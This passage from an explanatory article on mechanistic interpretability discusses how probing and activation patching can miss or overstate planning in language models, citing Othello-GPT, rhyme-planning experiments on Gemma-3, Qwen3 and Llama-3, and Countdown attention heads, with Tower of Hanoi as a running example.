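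The rules work in new games, so the model isn't just relying on memorised games. But they aren't a strategy in the usual sense either, because the model may go wrong in unusual positions they don't cover. Othello-GPT also learned to make legal moves rather than good ones, so even its accurate picture of the board doesn't show that it has a strategy for winning.

One reader replied that a collection of local rules may be close to the best a network of this kind can do. A separate comment suggested studying grokking next, because the two cases seem alike.

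A Hanoi solver could similarly use separate rules for many small arrangements of disks. It might solve most randomly chosen positions and still have no representation of "clear the largest disk". A tester who found only these local rules would have learned something about how the solver works that they couldn't infer from its success rate.

### What these methods can miss

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026) give a clear example in *Where's the Plan?*, again using rhyming couplets. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme.

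Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme substantially. At the most effective layer, it used the new rhyme in 63% of its attempts, although this figure is based on only five pairs of prompts. The same change had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Both kept using the last word of the first line and didn't rely on the information present at the line break. Llama-3.1-70B was the largest model in the study, so larger models didn't necessarily plan at the line break.

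Probes can also score well by picking up superficial cues in the text, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes. The spare peg in a standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle is one such cue.

If researchers fail to find something in a model, it may still be there in a form they didn't look for. In the original Othello study, linear probes that classified discs as black or white did worse than more flexible probes. Later linear probes were almost perfect because they instead classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

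Patching can fail in a similar way when a model spreads information across several components. Ma and Rui patched the attention heads most likely to carry the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B. Patching one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but patching five at once produced the new rhyme 46% of the time, so testing only single heads would have missed their combined effect.

Even a successful search may find only part of a mechanism. In the Countdown number game, Lee and colleagues stopped a model from recognising its own correct answers by disabling as few as three of its 576 attention heads. Disabling different sets of heads, selected in other ways, also worked, so the researchers describe the heads as a critical component, not the whole circuit.

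The result may also apply only to the examples the researchers tested. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), another study of Othello-GPT, limits its findings to certain inputs. A mechanism that explains the model's moves on one board may play no role in its moves on another.

Researchers can check how widely a mechanism applies by looking for it in other settings. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) first identified attention heads that track how much of a sentence is left when the prompt specifies its length. The researchers then searched ordinary text and found the same mechanism at work in other tasks, including predicting where tweets end and formatting tables. Someone who found that a model represents a subgoal in the standard three-disk Tower of Hanoi could look for that subgoal with ten disks,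 other goal pegs and scrambled starting positions. They would need to repeat the patching in those cases, since the model might still represent the subgoal without using it to choose its moves.
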